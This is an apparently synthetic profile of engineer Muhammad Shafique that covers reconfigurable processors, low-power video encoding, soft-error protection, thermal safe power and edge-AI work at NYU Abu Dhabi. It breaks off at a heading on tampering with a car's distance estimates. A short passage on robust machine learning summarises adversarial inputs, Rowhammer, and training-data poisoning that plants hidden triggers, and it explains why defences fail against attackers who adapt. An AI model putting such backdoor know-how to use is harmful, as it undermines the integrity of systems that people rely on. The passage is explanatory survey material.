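# Muhammad Shafique: from a doctorate in Karlsruhe to the eBRAIN Lab at NYU Abu Dhabi

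## What did Muhammad Shafique build for his doctorate at Karlsruhe?

Muhammad Shafique is a computer engineer who works on energy-efficient chips, reliable hardware and machine learning. He is a professor at New York University Abu Dhabi, where he directs the eBRAIN Lab. The NYU Tandon School of Engineering, where he also holds a faculty appointment, gives these dates for his main posts:

- 2003 to 2006: senior embedded systems engineer in the video group of the company Streaming Networks
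- October 2006 to December 2010: research assistant at the Chair for Embedded Systems, Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), Germany
- January 2011 to September 2016: research group leader at the same chair
- October 2016 to August 2020: full professor at TU Wien, Vienna
- since September 2020: New York University Abu Dhabi

KIT awarded Shafique a doctorate in computer science, magna cum laude, in 2011. He worked on embedded systems, which are computers built into a device for a fixed job, usually with tight limits on energy, cost and heat. For a battery-powered device that encodes video, he built a video encoder and an energy manager for the processor that runs it. Both adjust while the device is running.

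### Training and first jobs

Shafique earned a B.Sc. in engineering from the University of Engineering and Technology in Lahore in 2000, finishing first with four gold medals. In 2001 he worked for WorldCall Multimedia as a planning engineer on a cable-television network of optical fibre and coaxial cable. In 2003 he earned an M.Sc. in information technology from the Pakistan Institute of Engineering and Applied Sciences, again finishing first, with two more gold medals and a prize for the best thesis.

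He spent the next three years at Streaming Networks developing video coding systems. In October 2006 he moved to Karlsruhe to join the chair of Jörg Henkel, where video remained his test application. According to KIT, Henkel had earlier been a senior researcher at NEC Laboratories in Princeton.

### Why video encoding strains a battery

Raw video is too bulky to store or send uncompressed. H.264, a compression standard from 2003, reduces its size by using the similarity between consecutive frames. The encoder cuts each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, searches an earlier frame for a patch similar to each block, and stores only the displacement and any remaining difference. This search, called motion estimation, accounts for 80 percent or more of a video encoder's computation, according to *Adaptive Motion Estimation Processor for Autonomous Video Devices* (Dias, Momcilovic and colleagues,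 2007).

A common measure of similarity adds up the absolute differences between two patches, pixel by pixel, which takes 256 differences per candidate. An encoder that tries every displacement of up to 16 pixels in each direction has 33 × 33 = 1,089 candidates, so it computes nearly 279,000 differences for each block. A small frame of 352 by 288 pixels holds 396 blocks. At 30 frames a second, the encoder computes about 3.3 billion differences for each second of video, which would take 33 seconds on a 100 MHz processor that managed one per clock cycle.

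Practical encoders therefore skip most of the candidates. How many they can safely skip depends on the picture, since a football match filmed with a moving camera needs more candidates than a newsreader in front of a still background. The battery level and the user's demands also change. Hardware big enough for the busiest scene wastes power during quiet ones, while hardware sized for the average scene is too slow for busy ones.

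The choice of chip makes this worse. A general-purpose processor uses hundreds of times more energy per H.264 frame than a circuit built only for H.264, but nobody can change that circuit after manufacture. An application-specific processor falls between the two. It has a few extra instructions for the most compute-intensive loops, but its designers also have to fix those instructions before production.

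A reconfigurable processor can rewire part of its own circuitry while it runs to gain instructions suited to the current task. The rewirable part is typically a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of logic whose connections depend on data loaded into it. In *Cross-Architectural Design Space Exploration Tool for Reconfigurable Processors*, Bauer, Shafique and Henkel describe the appeal of these processors as a compromise between flexibility and speed that does not tie the chip to one field of application.

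### RISPP, the processor he started from

The reconfigurable processor at Henkel's chair was RISPP, short for Rotating Instruction Set Processing Platform. It was the doctoral project of Shafique's colleague Lars Bauer, who defended his thesis, *RISPP*, in December 2009. Shafique also had a large share in the work. He co-authored all nine publications that Bauer lists as part of the thesis, and Bauer wrote of him in the acknowledgements: "Without him, the work would not have been what it became."

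In earlier reconfigurable processors, the programmer or the compiler decided in advance which accelerators to load and when, without knowing which other programs would compete for the space or what the input would look like. Loading was also slow, because reconfiguring part of an FPGA takes milliseconds, and a 100 MHz processor runs 100,000 cycles in one millisecond. A larger accelerator does more work in parallel but takes longer to load, so it takes longer to produce a net time saving.

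Bauer's remedy was to build each special instruction (a single command that replaces a long run of ordinary ones) from smaller reloadable blocks. The same instruction then exists in several versions, from small and slow to large and fast, and a faster version can add to the blocks of a slower one. *mRTS* (2011), by Ahmed, Shafique and colleagues, reports that one such block takes 1.2 milliseconds to load. If the fastest version needs four blocks, an instruction that came in one piece would be unusable for 4.8 milliseconds, or 480,000 cycles. With separate blocks, the instruction can start working after 1.2 milliseconds and speed up as the others load. Until the first block loads, the core processor does the same calculation with its ordinary instructions, and the program itself stays the same throughout.

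The run-time system, the software and circuitry that manages all this during operation, has four jobs:

1. Predict which special instructions the next stretch of the program will need, and how often. The forecast starts from hints in the program, and the system corrects it by counting what actually happens.
2. Select a version of each instruction such that all of them fit into the available space.
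3. Put the loading operations in order, since the hardware can carry out only one at a time.
4. Choose which of the blocks already present to overwrite.

Selecting which version of each loop to use is the computationally hard part. For six heavily used loops of the H.264 encoder, Ahmed and colleagues counted more than 78 million combinations of versions. That is too many to search between two frames, so their system uses a shortcut that gives more space to the loops that contribute most to overall speed.

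Ahmed and colleagues also show why a choice made in advance goes wrong. Their chip has two kinds of rewirable hardware: an FPGA, and an array of small arithmetic units that reloads in 0.00015 milliseconds but suits fewer operations. Their example is the deblocking filter, the step that smooths visible edges between blocks. They calculate the benefit of an accelerator as

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{\text{software time} \times n}{\text{loading time} + \text{hardware time} \times n}$$

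where $n$ is the number of times the filter runs. Take invented round figures for the filter: 900 cycles in software, 100 on the FPGA and 300 on the arithmetic array, with two blocks to load in either case. At 100 MHz, loading costs 240,000 cycles on the FPGA and 30 on the array. If the filter runs 500 times, the array gives a speed-up of 3.0 and the FPGA only about 1.6. At 5,000 runs the array still gives 3.0, but the FPGA reaches 6.1, because the loading cost now spreads over ten times as much work. In the real encoder the number of runs changed from frame to frame, and the best version changed with it.

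On an H.264 encoder, Bauer measured RISPP running up to 2.38 times as fast as Molen and up to 7.19 times as fast as Proteus, two earlier reconfigurable processors. It ran up to 3.06 times as fast as an application-specific processor with fixed instructions, and up to 25.7 times as fast as a general-purpose processor with no special instructions. Bauer, Shafique and Henkel (2008), in *Efficient Resource Utilization for an Extensible Processor Through Dynamic Instruction Set Adaptation*, also give averages of 17.6 times over the general-purpose processor but only 1.4 times over the application-specific one. The 1.4 figure is the better guide to what rewiring adds, since most of the 17.6 comes from having special instructions.

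The work brought Shafique his first research prize at Karlsruhe. Bauer, Shafique and colleagues' *Run-time System for an Extensible Embedded Processor with Dynamic Instruction Set* (2008) won a best paper award in the design methods and tools track at Design, Automation and Test in Europe (DATE), a leading conference on chip design. An online entry for the paper gives a speed-up of up to 3.1 times over application-specific processors, with the same average of 1.4, but these figures probably belong to the journal article, because the entry's abstract opens with the same words. Another RISPP paper from 2008, on selecting instructions at run time, won an award from HiPEAC, a European research network for computer architecture.

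### The thesis: saving energy in the encoder and the processor

RISPP was built for speed. In his own thesis, *Architectures for adaptive low-power embedded multimedia systems* (2011), Shafique aimed instead to reduce energy use while keeping the encoder fast enough to keep up with the video, since finishing early has no benefit. He and Henkel also published a book on the subject, *Hardware/Software Architectures for Low-Power Embedded Multimedia Systems* (2011), which uses RISPP as the detailed benchmark for the processor.

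They first measured where a video-conferencing application spends its time, then compared the tools of several video standards. The standards had enough in common to make H.264 a reasonable test case for the others.

Part of the improvement needed no new hardware. H.264 lets a block move by a fraction of a pixel, so the encoder has to calculate values that lie between the real pixels. In a 2010 article in the *Journal of Signal Processing Systems*, Shafique, Bauer and Henkel rearranged the encoder to cut this work, and the step ran about 60 times faster on average on an ordinary MIPS processor. (That is one step, and the encoder as a whole gained far less.)

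Next, Shafique and Henkel reduced the number of options the encoder examines. It can encode a block whole or split it, and it can predict the block from an earlier frame or from its neighbours. The exhaustive method tries every option and keeps the one with the best balance between file size and picture quality. Their encoder instead adapts the amount of work to the video.

For motion estimation they introduced Energy-Quality Classes, settings of the search that trade energy against picture quality. A search that stops after 50 of the 1,089 candidates does less than 5 percent of the work of a full search. It will probably find an equally good match in a still scene, but in a fast one it may miss the best patch, and the encoder must then use more bits for the remaining difference or accept a worse picture. The sensible setting therefore depends on both the scene and the battery, so the encoder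 has to choose it during operation. Shafique had approached this in stages, with a power-aware motion estimator in *3-tier dynamically adaptive power-aware motion estimator for h.264/AVC video encoding* (2008) and a scheme that predicts an energy budget for the search in *enBudget* (2010).

The algorithms had to avoid any loss of quality that viewers would notice. Shafique and Henkel compared them with exhaustive search and exhaustive mode decision, as well as with other fast encoders. The exhaustive methods are the harder test because a fast encoder can outperform other fast encoders and still produce a visibly worse picture than the standard permits.

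The processor's side of the problem is which special instructions to load. Shafique, Bauer and Henkel (2009), in *REMiS*, select the set that needs the least energy under the current limits on speed and space. In simplified form, the energy that one version of an instruction uses is

$$E = P_{\text{leak}} \cdot t + E_{\text{run}} \cdot n + E_{\text{load}}$$

The first term is leakage, the current that seeps through a circuit whenever it has power, even when it isn't computing. The second is the energy used by $n$ executions, and the third is the energy used to load the circuit. The fastest version often doesn't use the least energy, because it takes up more hardware, which leaks more and takes more energy to load. The extra speed has no benefit if a smaller version can finish the frame in time.

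Even a well-chosen instruction set leaves some circuits idle. While the encoder runs the deblocking filter, the circuits for motion estimation sit idle but still leak power. Shafique addressed this with "Selective Instruction Set Muting", described in a paper that was a best paper candidate at the 2010 International Conference on Computer-Aided Design (ICCAD). Muting an instruction means cutting the power to its circuits with sleep transistors, which are small switches built into the supply lines.

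There are several muting modes, which switch off different parts of the hardware. The distinction matters because an FPGA of the usual kind keeps its wiring pattern in memory cells, and these leak as well. If only the logic loses power, the instruction can return almost at once. Switching off the memory too would save more, but the pattern disappears and the processor has to load it again. That pays only if the circuit stays idle long enough:

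$$t_{\text{idle}} > \frac{E_{\text{load}}}{P_{\text{leak}}}$$

If loading took 100 microjoules and leakage were 10 milliwatts (both invented figures), the break-even point would be 10 milliseconds, about a third of the time available for one frame at 30 frames a second. A wrong forecast can therefore waste energy. To save power, Shafique's design depended on the same prediction that RISPP used to gain speed.

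All of these choices require an estimate of how much energy each instruction consumes, and the processor needs that estimate while it is running. Shafique and Henkel built a power model from laboratory measurements. They measured complete versions of special instructions, then the parts for computation, communication and memory, and they measured the loading process separately. The energy manager uses this model to make its choices, and they also used it to estimate the encoder's energy consumption. This is a reasonable way to study hardware at the design stage, but the encoder's energy results depend on the model's accuracy. An error in the model could lead to poor choices by the manager and also keep the evaluation from revealing them.

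After his doctorate, Shafique kept working on the scheme as leader of his own group at KIT. In *Adaptive Energy Management for Dynamically Reconfigurable Processors* (2014), he, Bauer and Henkel applied it to two different processors, which is some evidence that the method does not depend on the details of one design.

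## How did his work move from chips to machine learning?

Shafique led a research group within Henkel's chair at KIT until 2016. That year he became full professor of Computer Architecture and Robust Energy-Efficient Technologies at TU Wien and head of a group of the same name. The NYU Tandon School of Engineering dates his start in Vienna to October 2016, while the TU Wien news item *Most Influential Scholar Award for Muhammad Shafique* (Vitt, 2020) gives November.

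As transistors shrink, chips make more random errors and produce more heat per square millimetre. At KIT his group worked on both problems. In Vienna he turned to neural networks, which have the same problems because they run on chips, and which attackers can also target.

### Code that limits the damage from hardware faults

A correctly designed chip can still make mistakes. A particle from a cosmic ray, or from impurities in the chip's packaging, can deposit enough charge to turn a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Engineers call this a soft error because the circuit is undamaged. The usual protection is to do the computation two or three times and compare the results. In software, this multiplies running time and memory use by two to three or more (Rehman, 2015, *Reliable Software for Unreliable Hardware*, KIT doctoral thesis), which is more than most embedded systems can spare.

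The thesis grew out of a conference paper with the same main title, in which Rehman, Shafique and colleagues (2011) moved part of the protection into the compiler, the program that translates source code into processor instructions. Compilers normally aim for speed, but theirs looks for the most reliable version of the code that stays within a maximum slowdown set by the user.

To do this, the compiler needs an estimate of how exposed each instruction is. Rehman calls this estimate the Instruction Vulnerability Index, the probability that a soft error corrupts the instruction's result. It depends on how many bits are at risk, for how long, and how fault-prone that part of the processor is. For example, a 32-bit value that waits in a register for 100 clock cycles before the program uses it has 3,200 bit-cycles of exposure. If the compiler reorders the code so that the value waits only 10 cycles,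 exposure falls to 320 with no added instructions.

Errors also differ in their effects. A corrupted pixel value leaves a wrong dot in the picture, but a corrupted memory address or jump target can crash the program. Rehman therefore treats loads, stores, branches, jumps and calls as critical, and the compiler rewrites the program to execute fewer of them. For instance, a loop of 64 passes executes a branch after each pass, but if the compiler combines every four passes into one, the loop needs only 16 branches. Calculating a value instead of fetching it from a table saves a load, but may take longer.

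In fault-injection tests, Rehman and colleagues counted 60 to 80 percent fewer application failures than with code compiled for speed, averaged over several fault rates and scenarios. In the thesis, failures are crashes, hangs and aborts, while wrong outputs are a separate category. That priority makes sense for a video player, but in a medical device a plausible wrong number could be worse than a crash, so the reduction in failures would matter less. The faults in the thesis were also simulated, so the results depend on how realistic the fault model is. Rehman sets the fault rate per million clock cycles, so slower code receives more faults, which makes the comparison fairer.

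The group then moved from rewriting code to duplicating selected parts of it. Rehman, Shafique and colleagues (2013) observed in *Leveraging Variable Function Resilience for Selective Software Reliability on Unreliable Hardware* that duplicating everything often adds too much overhead. To choose which instructions to protect, Rehman's thesis adds two estimates to the vulnerability index. One is the chance that an error disappears before it reaches the output, as when the program multiplies a corrupted number by zero. The other is how many outputs the error affects if it survives. With a permitted slowdown of 50 percent, selective protection gave 4.84 times the reliability of earlier methods.

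Semeen Rehman was first author of both papers. In her thesis, she thanks Shafique as her project leader for his technical guidance. Her second examiner was Sri Parameswaran of the University of New South Wales, where Shafique had been a visiting fellow in August and September 2013.

### Thermal safe power

The group kept working with video encoding, which it studied as a source of heat. *Low Power Design of the Next-Generation High Efficiency Video Coding* (Shafique and Henkel, 2014) used HEVC as its test case. HEVC compresses video about twice as well as its predecessor, H.264, but makes nearly four times as many memory accesses. Shafique and Henkel pointed a thermal camera at a dual-core Intel processor while it encoded a clip. The temperature averaged 49 °C at a coarse quality setting and 53 °C when the same clip was encoded at a finer one.

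As transistors shrank, the power each one needed used to fall in proportion to its area, so a given area of chip stayed about as hot from one generation to the next. This is no longer true, and a chip with dozens of cores would overheat if it ran them all at full speed. Engineers call the part that has to stay off "dark silicon".

Manufacturers specify a chip's thermal design power, the wattage its cooling can carry away, and system designers commonly use it as a fixed limit for the whole chip. If the chip still overheats, an emergency mechanism slows it down or switches cores off. Pagani, Khdr and colleagues (2014), in *TSP*, showed why a fixed limit works badly. They simulated a 16-core chip with an emergency threshold of 80 °C and a 90 W limit shared equally among the active cores. The last two columns give their alternative, thermal safe power (TSP), the power each active core can use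 without overheating, given how many cores are active.

| Active cores | Equal share of 90 W | Hottest core | TSP per core | TSP, all active cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.55 W | 98.8 °C | 14.67 W | 58.7 W |
| 6 | 15.03 W | 86.3 °C | 12.74 W | 76.4 W |
| 8 | 11.27 W | 80.0 °C | 11.27 W | 90.2 W |
| 12 | 7.52 W | 73.2 °C | 9.33 W | 112.0 W |
| 16 | 5.64 W | 69.5 °C | 8.06 W | 129.0 W |

The 90 W limit is right for eight active cores. It is unsafe for four, because the same heat comes from a smaller area, and it leaves more than 10 degrees of headroom unused for sixteen.

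The journal version, by Pagani, Khdr and colleagues (2016), *Thermal Safe Power (TSP)*, gives the formula for a known set of active cores:

$$P_{\text{TSP}} = \min_{i} \frac{T_{\text{DTM}} - P_{\text{inact}} \sum_{j=1}^{M} b^{-1}_{i,k_j}(1-q_j) - \sum_{j=1}^{N} b^{-1}_{i,j}\left(p^{\text{blocks}}_j + T_{\text{amb}}\, g_j\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} b^{-1}_{i,k_j}\, q_j}$$

Here $i$ runs over all the blocks of the chip, and $b^{-1}_{i,k_j}$ is the number of degrees by which one watt in core $j$ warms block $i$. The variable $q_j$ is 1 if core $j$ is active and 0 if not. The numerator is the headroom, which is the emergency threshold $T_{\text{DTM}}$ minus the heat from idle cores, the heat from other parts such as caches, and the temperature of the surroundings. The denominator is the warming of block $i$ when every active core uses one watt. Dividing gives the power per active core at which block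 $i$ would just reach the threshold, and the minimum over all blocks is the power at which the first block reaches it. A final check lowers the result if the total would exceed what the power supply can deliver.

An invented example strips this down. Say there are 40 K of headroom, and each watt heats its own core by 4 K and every other core by 1 K. Then $m$ active cores may each use

$$\frac{40}{4 + (m-1)} \text{ watts}$$

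which is 10 W for one core, 8 W for two and 5.7 W for four. The chip's total meanwhile rises from 10 W to 16 W and then to about 23 W. A fixed limit of 16 W would let a single core heat up by 64 K, while four cores sharing it would use only 28 K of the 40 available.

On a real chip, position matters too, because cores heat each other more when they are close together. Six active cores on the simulated chip can use up to 12.74 W each when crowded into a corner, but 14.64 W when spread out. Software that controls the placement can calculate the limit for the actual arrangement while the chip runs. Without that control, software can look up the worst case for each number of cores in a table prepared at design time, which is where the TSP values above come from. To find the worst case for $m$ cores, the algorithm picks the $m$ cores that heat each block most, one block at a time, so it doesn't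 have to try every arrangement.

Pagani and colleagues also simulated a 64-core chip running four programs, one of them an H.264 encoder. Worst-case TSP gave 50 percent higher performance than the fixed limits and 14 percent more than a boosting scheme that briefly exceeds the limit and then lets the chip cool. It also allowed 54 cores to be active, against 37 under a fixed limit of 150 W. Some of the performance gain probably comes from how the simulation handled overheating. Its emergency mechanism blocked 67 percent of clock cycles, so any limit that often triggered it would perform poorly.

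The basic formula also describes temperatures that have settled. When the set of active cores changes, newly active cores can heat up before the others have cooled down. In one simulated sequence, the chip overshot the threshold by 15 degrees even though every step obeyed its limit. Calculating TSP for 69.5 °C instead of 80 °C prevented this overshoot but gave up some of the extra power. In *DBP*, Wang, He and colleagues later reported better results than TSP with a method that chooses the positions of the active cores and calculates a separate limit for each. Pagani and colleagues had already sketched separate limits in an appendix to their talk, but a single limit for all active cores is easier to use.

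KIT developed TSP with partners in Dortmund and Hong Kong. Santiago Pagani of KIT was first author of the 2014 paper, and Shafique was one of its seven authors.

### The same concerns in neural networks

Much of the early Vienna work was on approximate computing, which accepts small arithmetic errors in return for smaller circuits that use less energy. For example, a simple approximate adder adds the upper bits of two numbers correctly, but sets each of the lowest two bits of the result to 1 if either number has a 1 in that position. It calculates 5 + 3 as 7. Such errors may do no harm in motion estimation, where the encoder selects the patch that differs least, because a small error in each sum seldom changes which patch it selects.

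Shafique co-authored a paper on this use in March 2017, five months after the move. The publication list on TU Wien's page for *Bharath Srinivas Prabakaran*, one of Shafique's co-authors, also includes papers on approximate multipliers for FPGAs (2018) and approximate processing of biological signals in small devices (2019). The technique suits neural networks for the same reason it suits motion estimation. A network that classifies images adds up many products and picks the class with the highest score, so small errors often don't change the answer.

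Hardware faults can produce much larger errors. If a particle flips the highest exponent bit of the number 0.5 in the common 32-bit floating-point format, the number becomes about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ and may distort everything the network calculates from it. Two remedies cost far less than adding a second chip. Activation clipping cuts off any intermediate value above a threshold set from fault-free runs. For permanent faults, engineers can map the broken arithmetic units in an accelerator (a chip built for neural networks) and remove the connections that would use them.

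These remedies appear in Shafique, Naseer and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Machine Learning Systems*, an overview that he signed from TU Wien with co-authors in Cyprus, Zurich and Seoul. It came out in January 2021, after he had left. They divide robustness into security, where there is an attacker, and reliability, where there isn't. An adversarial attack, an input altered on purpose so that the model misreads it, succeeds when

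$$f(x) \neq f(x + \delta x + EN), \qquad \delta x \leq \epsilon$$

where $f$ is the network, $x$ the original input, $\delta x$ the alteration, $\epsilon$ the limit that keeps it inconspicuous, and $EN$ the noise already present in the surroundings. Without the $\delta x$, the same inequality describes a network that fog or a change in brightness has misled. In both cases the input lies close to a boundary between two classes, and a small push takes it across.

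Hardware gives another reason to study the two together. Repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in adjacent rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. It is a reliability defect, but an attacker who can run a program on the machine can trigger it deliberately.

Attackers can also compromise a system well before it is in use. A company that sends its training data to an outside server risks having poisoned examples added, which train the network to misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. An untrusted factory can add a malicious circuit to the chip. Once the device is in the field, its power consumption and response times can reveal enough about the network for someone to copy it.

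The overview gives a pessimistic account of the available defences. Training on known attacks helps against those attacks but can leave the network open to stronger ones. Filters that smooth the input remove some adversarial noise, until the attacker takes the filter into account. Pruning idle neurons removes a place to hide a trigger, so attackers train the trigger into the neurons that the network needs. The parallel between security and reliability fails here because attackers, unlike cosmic rays, adapt to the protection. The compiler work at KIT could rely on average fault rates, but a defence against an attacker has to hold in the worst case.

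Shafique and colleagues therefore put much of their hope in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that no input within a given range leads to a wrong answer. Testing can check only the inputs that are tried. But large networks were hard to verify. When they wrote, exact methods based on logical satisfiability could handle networks of up to about 20,000 neurons, and only for small regions around chosen inputs. Approximate methods handled larger networks by verifying a simplified model.

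Their account of the approximate methods seems to contain a mistake. They describe the simplified model as an over-approximation, meaning that it covers everything the real network can do and more. If such a model is safe, the network must be safe too, but a counterexample found in the model may not occur in the network. They write the opposite, that counterexamples are always real and that a network without any may still be unsafe. A reader who followed their description would trust the wrong result.

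The other difficulty was the overhead of protection. A car can carry a spare computer, but a wearable health monitor can't. The overview gives the example of Tesla's self-driving computer, which has two chips so that one can back up the other. It calls for protection that has less overhead and works across hardware and software, which is close to what the KIT group had tried to build for ordinary programs.

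A large project from these years, Trustworthy IoT for CPS, also dealt with small connected devices. IoT stands for the internet of things, and CPS for cyber-physical systems, in which computers monitor and control physical equipment. Austria's research promotion agency, the FFG, funded the project. Vitt describes it as a flagship project worth more than 5 million euros with Shafique as project lead, but doesn't list the partners or say how much of the money went to TU Wien.

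### What the awards measure

The 2011 paper on reliable code and the 2014 paper on TSP both won best paper awards at CODES+ISSS, a conference on designing hardware and software together. Another paper from Shafique's group, on reliable cache memory, won in 2015.

In 2015, Shafique received the Outstanding New Faculty Award from SIGDA, the design automation group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The award recognises an individual's potential as a researcher or teacher in electronic design automation, and typically has one winner a year worldwide. It is the strongest evidence of how specialists in his field saw him at the time.

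In 2020 he came sixth in chip technology on the AI 2000 list of most influential scholars. AMiner, an academic search system developed at Tsinghua University, compiles the list automatically from citations. For chip technology it counted papers from 2009 to 2019 at three conferences: the International Solid-State Circuits Conference, the Design Automation Conference, and the Symposium on Field Programmable Gate Arrays. These had published 5,266 papers by 19,513 authors, so sixth place is a high rank. But the count left out CODES+ISSS and the journals, so it didn't include the original reliable-code paper or the TSP papers. Although the list has AI in its name, the ranking is also poor evidence of his standing in machine learning, since the category was chip technology and more than half of the period fell before his move to Vienna.

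## What does the eBRAIN Lab in Abu Dhabi do, and who works there?

In September 2020 Shafique moved from Vienna to NYU Abu Dhabi as a professor of computer engineering. His eBRAIN Lab there works mainly on edge AI, which runs on the device itself rather than in a data centre. Much of this is also embodied AI, which controls a physical machine such as a robot, vehicle or prosthesis. NYU Abu Dhabi's job advertisement *Post-Doctoral Associate* gives the long-term aim as putting "an energy-efficient and secure electronic brain" into such devices. The advertised post covers language models small enough to run on them, and ways to stop those models from generating fabricated information.

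Shafique's NYU Abu Dhabi faculty page, *Muhammad Shafique*, also lists him as Global Network Professor of Electrical and Computer Engineering at NYU Tandon in New York. NYU created this title for faculty at its Abu Dhabi and Shanghai campuses. Under NYU's *Cross Appointments* (2023), holders may teach and supervise students in the partner department, which also takes part in their promotion and tenure reviews. The department pays none of their salary, and they have no part in running it. Shafique and Ramesh Karri of Tandon jointly advise a doctoral student who works on language models and security. NYU no longer gives the title to people hired through searches that began on or after 1 June 2020, so the search that brought Shafique to Abu Dhabi presumably started earlier.

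A May 2026 biography in *Q-PhotoNAS* (Elnakhal, Marchisio and colleagues, 2026) lists a second laboratory under Shafique's direction, iCAS, but does not describe its work. He is also an investigator or co-principal investigator in several of the university's research centres. The notes for his November 2024 talk, *Energy-Efficient and Secure EdgeAI Systems* (Shafique, 2024), list four, covering AI and robotics, cyber security, urban networks, and quantum and topological systems.

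### The people

Elnakhal and colleagues give posts as of May 2026 for two of the lab's leaders, Alberto Marchisio and Nouhaila Innan. For the others, the table shows the affiliation on a 2025 paper. Amira Guesmi's entry comes from *Muhammad Shafique 0001*, Shafique's page in the computer science bibliography dblp, which doesn't record where co-authors work.

| Person | Main subject | Position and date |
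|---|---|---|
| Alberto Marchisio | Efficient hardware and software for machine learning, including quantum | Research group leader, eBRAIN Lab (May 2026) |
| Nouhaila Innan | Quantum machine learning | Research team lead, eBRAIN Lab, and postdoctoral associate at the quantum centre (May 2026) |
| Muhammad Abdullah Hanif | Approximate computing, security of vision systems | eBRAIN Lab (July 2025) |
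| Rachmad Vidya Wicaksana Putra | Spiking neural networks | eBRAIN Lab (April 2025) |
| Abdul Basit | Prostheses and robots | eBRAIN Lab (August 2025) |
| Amira Guesmi | Attacks on vision systems, and defences | Co-author (September 2025) |
| Bassem Ouni | Security of vision systems | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi (July 2025) |

Marchisio is a link to the Vienna years. He earned his doctorate at TU Wien in September 2023, three years after Shafique had left.

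### Awards and publications since the move

In 2021, Shafique received a research excellence award from ASPIRE, an Abu Dhabi funding body, and NYU put him on its faculty honours list. He returned to the AI 2000 list for chip technology in 2022 and 2023, and received honourable mentions in 2024 and 2025.

His 2026 biography lists 10 books, more than 25 book chapters, more than 450 journal and conference papers, and more than 200 preprints. The number of papers is credible, since dblp listed 138 journal articles and 308 conference papers as of March 2026. Many of the preprints later appeared at conferences, so they count in both totals.

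For 2025, dblp lists 11 journal articles and 24 conference papers, about three a month. Shafique is first author of only one, so he is probably the supervisor and senior author for most of the lab's research, and the first authors deserve much of the credit for the details.

### A prosthetic arm steered by brain signals

Motorised prosthetic arms commonly read signals from the muscles that remain in the limb. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a spinal cord injury or a brainstem stroke may have too little muscle activity for this. Basit, Nawaz and colleagues (2025), in *CognitiveArm*, used electroencephalography (EEG) instead, which measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Their arm works in three steps:

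1. A headset with 16 electrodes samples the voltage on the scalp 125 times a second, and filters remove slow drift and mains hum.
2. A neural network on a small Nvidia board classifies the most recent stretch of signal as "left", "right" or "idle".
3. A microcontroller turns the result into movement. The user says "elbow", "arm" or "fingers" to choose which part moves, so three brain signals are enough to control several joints.

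To train the network, five healthy people aged 18 to 31 imagined moving their right hand to the right or their left hand to the left, or kept their minds calm. Each task lasted 10 seconds, followed by 10 seconds of rest, and each person supplied about five minutes of data over three sessions.

Basit and colleagues chose the network with an evolutionary search. It starts with random designs, scores each one, and combines and alters the best to make the next generation. In simplified notation, the score is

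$$S = w_A \cdot \hat{A} - w_P \cdot \hat{P}$$

where $\hat{A}$ is accuracy and $\hat{P}$ the number of parameters, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the weights $w_A$ and $w_P$ say how much each matters. From the final generation, the search takes the smallest network that reaches a required accuracy. Shafique had selected special instructions by much the same rule in his doctoral work.

The best combination of two networks reached 91 percent accuracy and took 0.075 seconds per decision. Pruning removed 70 percent of the connections and left accuracy at 90.1 percent, but the time fell only to 0.071 seconds, probably because the processor still multiplied by the zeros left behind. Storing the weights as 8-bit numbers halved the time to 0.036 seconds but sharply reduced accuracy. Basit and colleagues report a "reduction (38.5%)", which could mean a fall by 38.5 percent or a fall to 38.5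 percent, when random guessing among the three options would score 33 percent.

The time per decision is also a small part of the delay a user would notice. The best networks read 190 samples at once, or 1.52 seconds of signal. For about three-quarters of a second after the user changes their mind, most of that signal is still from before the change.

Basit and colleagues trained on four participants and tested on the fifth, which is demanding because EEG differs a lot between people. In live trials, participants moved the arm as they intended in 19 of 20 sessions. But eye movements, rather than imagined movement, may explain the high accuracy. Some of the electrodes sit on the forehead, where eye movements produce much larger voltages than the brain does, and someone who imagines moving a hand to the right may also glance right. The software filtered out blinks and similar disturbances,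 but Basit and colleagues report no experiment that rules out this explanation. They also have not yet shown that the arm works for the patients it is meant for.

They put the cost of the arm at $500, against $40,000 or more for several commercial arms that read muscle signals. The commercial arms are finished products with finer control, so comparing prices alone favors the prototype, but a low price matters a great deal in poorer countries.

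### Spiking networks and where the saving comes from

The units of a spiking neural network send brief pulses, and a chip designed for such networks can skip units that are not sending pulses, whereas an ordinary neural network recalculates every unit for every input. The chip can also replace many multiplications with additions, because a pulse is either present or absent.

Putra, Iftikhar and Shafique (2025), in *QSViT*, took an existing spiking vision transformer, a network that classifies an image by relating its parts to one another. It has 55.4 million weights, which occupy 211 MB at the usual 32 bits each. That is too much for many small devices, so they stored some of the weights with fewer bits. This is quantisation. For $b$ bits, it divides the range of the weights into equal steps of size $S$ and rounds each weight $w$ to a whole number of steps:

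$$S = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^b - 1}, \qquad w_q = \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{S}\right)$$

If the weights run from −1 to 1, for example, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.502 with 8 bits but 0.533 with 4.

This rounding reduces accuracy much more in some layers than in others. Putra and colleagues first quantised one part of the network at a time, at 16, 12, 8 and 4 bits, and checked which versions stayed within 5 percentage points of the original accuracy. The attention weights, which the network uses to relate parts of the image, missed this limit even at 16 bits, so the team kept them at 32. Most of the other parts could go down to 8 bits, and some to 4.

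Errors that are harmless alone can still add up. When every part used the lowest precision it had tolerated by itself, accuracy collapsed from 78.9 percent to 23.9. Putra and colleagues traced the problem to one block at 4 bits, and their chosen version uses 8 bits there. It reached 76.8 percent. (Where they report this result, they print the setting with 4 bits in that block, the same one that had scored 23.9 percent. This is presumably a misprint.)

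The chosen version needs 163 MB, 23 percent less, and power fell 21 percent, from 320 to 251 watts. Both savings come from the lower precision. The network used for comparison was also a spiking one, so the experiment doesn't measure how much spiking itself saves. The experiment ran on ordinary Nvidia graphics cards, which gain little from units that don't fire, and the network takes four time steps per image, while an ordinary transformer takes one.

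Lower power also doesn't guarantee lower energy use. A version that used 21 percent less power but took 27 percent longer would use about the same energy for the same task, and Putra and colleagues don't give running times. Their result is useful evidence that a spiking transformer can still work after compression. Somebody would have to run it on a chip built for spikes to find out whether it suits a battery-powered camera. Putra has worked on such chips too, in another 2025 paper listed by dblp.

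### Tampering with a car's judgement of distance

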